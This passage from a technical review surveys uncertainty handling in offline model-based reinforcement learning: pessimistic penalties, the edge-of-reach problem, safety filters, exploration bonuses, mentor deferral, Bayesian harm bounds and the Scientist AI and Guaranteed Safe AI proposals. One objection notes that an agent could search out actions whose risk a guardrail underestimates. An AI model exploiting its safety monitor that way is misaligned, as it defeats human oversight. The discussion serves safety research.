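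Yu and colleagues note that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to familiar states, which a halt state does not allow. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses halting. It ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region and shows that this is equivalent to planning with a halt state whose reward is zero. A zero reward deters the agent only if it could have earned more by continuing. If every step has a negative reward, as in a task where the agent should finish quickly, the agent would have a reason to seek the halt state.

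### What the penalties achieved

Yu and colleagues tested their method on twelve data sets from D4RL, a standard benchmark of simulated bodies that run or hop. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The penalty raised the score on eleven of the twelve data sets and raised the average from 23.5 to 36.7. On the other data set, which contained expert runs of a hopping body, the penalty reduced the score from 56 to 24, while a policy that imitated the data scored 112.

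They also changed the task after the data were recorded. A simulated cheetah that had learned to run was now rewarded for jumping while it ran. The penalised agent scored 4,017, compared with 2,971 for the same method without a penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded run. Pessimism therefore did not confine the agent to the recorded behaviour. A model should also help in this kind of task, because changing the reward does not change the dynamics of the body.

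Kidambi and colleagues reported the best known result in 12 of 20 test settings, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. Later methods kept the pessimism but applied it differently. COMBO lowers the critic's values instead of the rewards, RAMBO trains the model adversarially against the policy, and MOBILE uses a different uncertainty penalty. In a 2024 comparison on a newer version of the twelve data sets, MOPO averages 70, COMBO 67, RAMBO 68 and MOBILE 80. The gains since 2020 are therefore smaller and less consistent than the number of new methods might suggest.

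### Do the penalties correct model errors?

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they question why the penalties work. If the penalties work by correcting model errors, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. They therefore replaced the learned model with the simulator and changed nothing else. The uncertainty is then zero, so every method that penalises model uncertainty reduces to the same unpenalised procedure. For each body, the table shows the average score across three data sets. RAVL is Sims and colleagues' own method.

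| Simulated body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

Sims and colleagues attribute the failure to the edge-of-reach problem, in which short rollouts leave the critic's values for some states uncorrected during training. Suppose the cart's rollouts start from recorded states between 0 and 6 m and last two seconds, at no more than 1 m/s. They can reach 8 m, but a position of 7.5 m can only be the last state of a rollout. If the critic overestimates the value of that position, the policy learns to head there, and the error spreads to the values of other states.

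The evidence for this explanation is strong. In one test, the critic's values grew so large that they would have required rewards of around 100 million per step, but the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10, so the cause cannot have been a model that invented large rewards. In a simple test world with perfect dynamics, correcting the values of 0.4 per cent of the states restored good performance.

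RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their values. Critics tend to disagree about states they never trained on, so this lowers the values of edge-of-reach states. The method is still pessimistic, but about values rather than the model. Sims and colleagues found that the older penalties correlate with this disagreement, since both tend to rise with distance from the data. They conclude that the penalties had accidentally been solving the edge-of-reach problem.

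The experiment by Sims and colleagues shows that the penalties were doing something other than correcting the model, though it does not rule out that they sometimes correct it. The researchers acknowledge that models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, and they expect that harder environments may need both remedies. A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that an agent handles its model's ignorance well.

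### Averaging over models

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* questions the pessimism of many cautious methods, which choose the policy with the best result in the worst plausible model. It proposes a Bayesian alternative that chooses the policy with the best average result over all plausible models and lets the agent learn during use which model is right.

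The paper illustrates the difference with two slot machines and 100 pulls. The recorded data cover only the first machine, which pays 1 with probability 0.5. An agent with a large enough penalty plays that machine on every pull. A Bayesian agent tries the unknown machine a few times, then stays with the better of the two. If the unknown probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, always playing the better machine would win 62.5 times in 100 pulls on average (0.625 per pull), while the penalised agent averages 50 wins. The Bayesian agent's advantage is slightly less than this difference of 12.5, because it loses a few wins while trying the unknown machine.

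An agent loses at most one win from a bad pull of a bandit arm, but it can't recover a cart that runs off the end of the track. A Bayesian agent accounts for this permanent loss only if enough of its models include the danger. For example, if it had five networks and all of them predicted a dry floor, it would send the cart across even if the floor were wet.

On 33 benchmark data sets, the resulting algorithm, Neubay, performed about as well as leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. On realistic tasks, it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, or of medium quality with moderate coverage. This fits the slot-machine example, since an agent has little to gain from trying new actions if the data already contain good ones. Neubay still needed uncertainty estimates because it used ensemble disagreement to end its rollouts of 64 to 512 steps.

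### Refusing actions that lead into the unknown

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty for uncertainty. A *safety filter* instead checks each action that a policy or human operator proposes and, whatever its reward, replaces it if it could make a later failure unavoidable.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a filter on a latent model. The training data carry labels for visible failures, such as a toppled block, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to be negative when the code z represents one. The filter also needs to know whether failure is still avoidable, which it calculates by *reachability analysis*. Leaving out a discount factor that helps training, the safety value of a code is

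V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted next code. V is negative if the system has already failed or if every available action leads to failure later. Seo and colleagues then count ignorance as a failure by replacing ℓ(z) with

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where u is the model's epistemic uncertainty about the last transition, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling constant. A transition with u above ε now has the same effect as a toppled block.

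Suppose the cart's filter treats everything beyond 6 m as unknown and the strongest braking push is −0.5 m/s. A cart at 4 m with a speed of 1.5 m/s reaches 5.5 m after one second with a speed of 0.25 m/s, and it can stop before 6 m. At 1.8 m/s it reaches 5.8 m and still moves at 0.4 m/s, so it will cross 6 m a second later whatever it does. For this faster cart, V is therefore already negative at 4 m, although nothing there is unfamiliar, and an alarm that checked only the current state would go off too late.

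Seo and colleagues estimate u from an ensemble of latent predictors, using a version of the entropy formula for epistemic uncertainty. They set the threshold ε by conformal calibration on whole recorded runs, so that, with a chosen probability, u exceeds ε in at most a chosen fraction of the steps of a new run from the same source.

The first experiment used a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The model was trained on 1,000 safe runs and no failures. The filter recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states. A version that only measured how unusual the predicted code was recognised 56 per cent, because the model tends to predict a familiar-looking code for an unfamiliar situation. In one example, the model predicted that the car would enter an unfamiliar area and then jump back to a safe place. The result also depended on the threshold. Raising it by 0.3 reduced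 the share of unsafe states recognised to 43 per cent.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success (%) | Failure (%) | Not finished (%) | Actions replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
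| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Known failures and the spread of the ensemble's mean predictions | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

Adding epistemic uncertainty cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but it also meant replacing about five times as many actions. The last row had slightly fewer failures, mostly because the arm often did not finish. The choice between these two rows depends on how much worse a toppled stack is than an unfinished task.

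Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower, with a model trained on 720 recorded runs, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed the actions from 50 runs that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with the new filter than with one that ignored uncertainty. Because the test replayed recorded failures, it provides less evidence about kinds of collapse that nobody had recorded.

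Seo and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee that failures will never happen. It assumes that the system starts in a safe and familiar state and that the model predicts familiar transitions well, which may not be true. Because V keeps the lowest margin along a rollout, one uncertain step is enough for the filter to reject the plan, even if the later codes look familiar. Like the trust score of Wen and colleagues, the filter does not help when the measured uncertainty stays low while the error grows.

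### Seeking out the unknown

An agent that can still collect data has a reason to do the opposite. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, add uncertainty to the reward,

r = r_task + w·u,

where w is a positive weight and u is the disagreement between five small networks that predict the encoded form of the next observation. As the agent gathers data in a region, the networks come to agree and the bonus fades. A bonus for prediction error would not fade in front of a screen of random noise, because the next image would always be a surprise. Networks that have seen enough noise agree on the average image, so the disagreement bonus disappears there.

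The same design also protects the policy from bad rollouts. At each depth of a rollout, it tracks the mean and standard deviation of u across recent training batches. It flags a step if u is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that depth, and discards the whole rollout if at least a quarter of its steps are flagged (four in a 16-step rollout). Separate averages for each depth matter because u normally rises along a rollout, so a single threshold would penalise all long-range predictions. But the test is relative, so if most rollouts at a given depth are wrong, the average rises and the filter keeps them.

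Liu and colleagues added exploration and filtering to DreamerV3. In a simulated motorway task, after 100,000 training steps, this raised the average reward from 375 to 476 and the distance driven from 391 to 502 m. Each addition helped on its own, but the combination did best. Crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064, but it was about the same per metre driven, so the agent drove further but not more safely.

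The average score on six robot-control tasks rose from 457 to 608, and the method beat all its competitors on four of them. It also came first in four of five Atari games. Liu and colleagues chose these tasks and games because DreamerV3 did poorly on them, so gains elsewhere would probably be smaller. The results are consistent with Hansen and Wang's finding that data chosen by a warning signal can repair a world model.

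A failed experiment in a simulator wastes only time. On the real track, an agent with an exploration bonus would drive the cart across the 6-metre mark at whatever speed made the networks' predictions differ most, even if that speed was unsafe.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can avoid both paralysis and reckless experiments if it can defer to someone more competent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) analyses an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent has a prior over a countable class of environment models and updates it by Bayes' rule. It selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It then judges each policy by its result in the worst of these models, so a larger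 β makes the agent more pessimistic.

For the cart, the simplicity prior left the one-floor model with a probability of about 59 per cent, and the many two-floor models shared the other 41. With β = 0.5 the agent keeps only the one-floor model and crosses the mark. With β = 0.9 it must also keep about three quarters of the two-floor models. The cart runs off the track in some of these, so the agent stays on the recorded floor or asks the mentor.

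One of Cohen and Hutter's two main results is that, with a suitable model class and enough pessimism, the agent will, with high probability, never be the one to cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. The argument relies on underdetermination, since for any event that has never happened, some model fits the record perfectly and predicts that all reward will end once the event happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps this model in consideration and avoids the event, so designers do not have to list the dangers in advance.

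The other result is that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability of asking falls to zero. Each request to the mentor produces data where the agent needs them, as "I don't know" does for a KWIK learner. However, the agent may never find a better policy if that policy requires something the mentor has not done. The proof is also about an ideal agent that no one can run as a program, because it requires calculations over a huge class of models.

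### A bound on the probability of harm

A related proposal leaves the agent unchanged and estimates the risk of each candidate action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, seek an upper bound on the probability of harm under the unknown true hypothesis. Let P(τ | D) be the posterior probability of a hypothesis τ given data D, and h(τ) the probability of harm that τ predicts for the action. The method finds the hypothesis with the largest product P(τ | D)·h(τ), one that is plausible and predicts a high probability of harm, and uses its h(τ) as the risk estimate.

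Suppose that a guardrail considers three hypotheses about the floor ahead.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability of losing the cart | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Damp | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Oily | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The average probability of losing the cart is 5.5 per cent, but the cautious estimate is 50 per cent, which is the probability if the floor is damp. The cautious estimate is high enough if the floor is dry or damp, but too low if it is oily.

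The estimate is always high enough if the true hypothesis τ* has the largest posterior probability. The product of posterior probability and h is at least as large for the chosen hypothesis as for τ*, and the chosen hypothesis is no more probable, so its h must be at least as large. If the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, τ* eventually becomes the most probable hypothesis, provided that every other hypothesis predicts different data. The one-floor and two-floor cart models don't meet this condition on dry floor, where they predict the same data.

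Another form of the result does not need independent data. If the true hypothesis has prior probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δp. The reason is that 1/P(τ* | D) does not increase on average when the data really come from τ*, and a quantity like this rarely grows to 1/δ times its starting value. With the same probability,

h(τ*) ≤ max over τ of P(τ | D)·h(τ) / (δp).

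If p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the denominator is 0.0005. The damp floor's product of 0.045 then gives an upper limit of 90, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a risk below 1 per cent would require every product to be below 0.000005. A guardrail of this kind would therefore block the action whenever any hypothesis with a probability above five in a million predicted certain harm.

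### Scientist AI and Guaranteed Safe AI

Two research programmes build on explicit uncertainty about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does. Either result is derived from the world model, so it holds in the real world only as far as the model is accurate. The model therefore has to represent what is uncertain, for example by allowing a range of outcomes, so that the verifier can check all of them.

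*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *Scientist AI* that has no goals of its own in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing all of these theories instead of relying on the best one. The system could help with research and serve as a guardrail by estimating the risk of another agent's actions. Whereas MOPO lowers the reward when its model is uncertain, here a theory that predicts disaster keeps the estimated risk of an action high until evidence rules the theory out.

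Both proposals have gained institutional backing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, and Bengio launched the non-profit organisation LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Neither paper presented a working system for a general agent, and the world models of 2026 fall well short of what the proposals need. Liu and colleagues represent a model's uncertainty with five small networks, and the conformal threshold used by Seo and colleagues guarantees a rate of false alarms but not a rate of harm.

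### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the bound assumes the truth is among the hypotheses. If it is missing, the posterior settles on the least inaccurate of the false ones, as the cart model with a single friction factor does, and the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold in the real world. Supporters reply that the class of hypotheses can be extremely large. In Cohen and Hutter's theory, it can include any countable collection of environments. A weaker condition would also suffice, since the estimate is high enough whenever the selected hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

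A larger class loosens the bound, however, because the bound divides by the prior probability of the true model. The cart's simplicity prior gives each of the roughly one million two-floor models a probability of about one in two million. With δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a risk below 1 per cent would require every product to stay below about one in four billion. Each surviving two-floor model has a posterior far above that, so a single one that predicts the loss of the cart is enough to block the crossing.

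Exact posteriors over such classes are also impossible to calculate. Bengio and colleagues propose to train neural networks to approximate them, and expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. That is reasonable for questions that resemble the training data, but approximations tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. The guarantees hold for the exact posterior, not necessarily for an approximation. Keeping the guardrail free of goals removes one source of danger, but an agent that searches for actions the guardrail will accept may still find ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates, just as a planner exploits errors in its model.

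Caution can also stop an agent from doing something safe. On a track that is dry throughout, data from the first 6 m would fit the two-floor models just as well as on the oily track, so the guardrail would block the crossing there too, however many more runs the cart made on those 6 m. In Cohen and Hutter's approach, the mentor's actions supply the missing evidence. A designer can also lower the required level of safety, or first allow an experiment that is harmless under every plausible hypothesis, such as sending the cart across at 0.1 m/s. These approaches work if someone can cross safely or a harmless test exists. If the mentor always stops at 6 m, the agent has no reason to go further.
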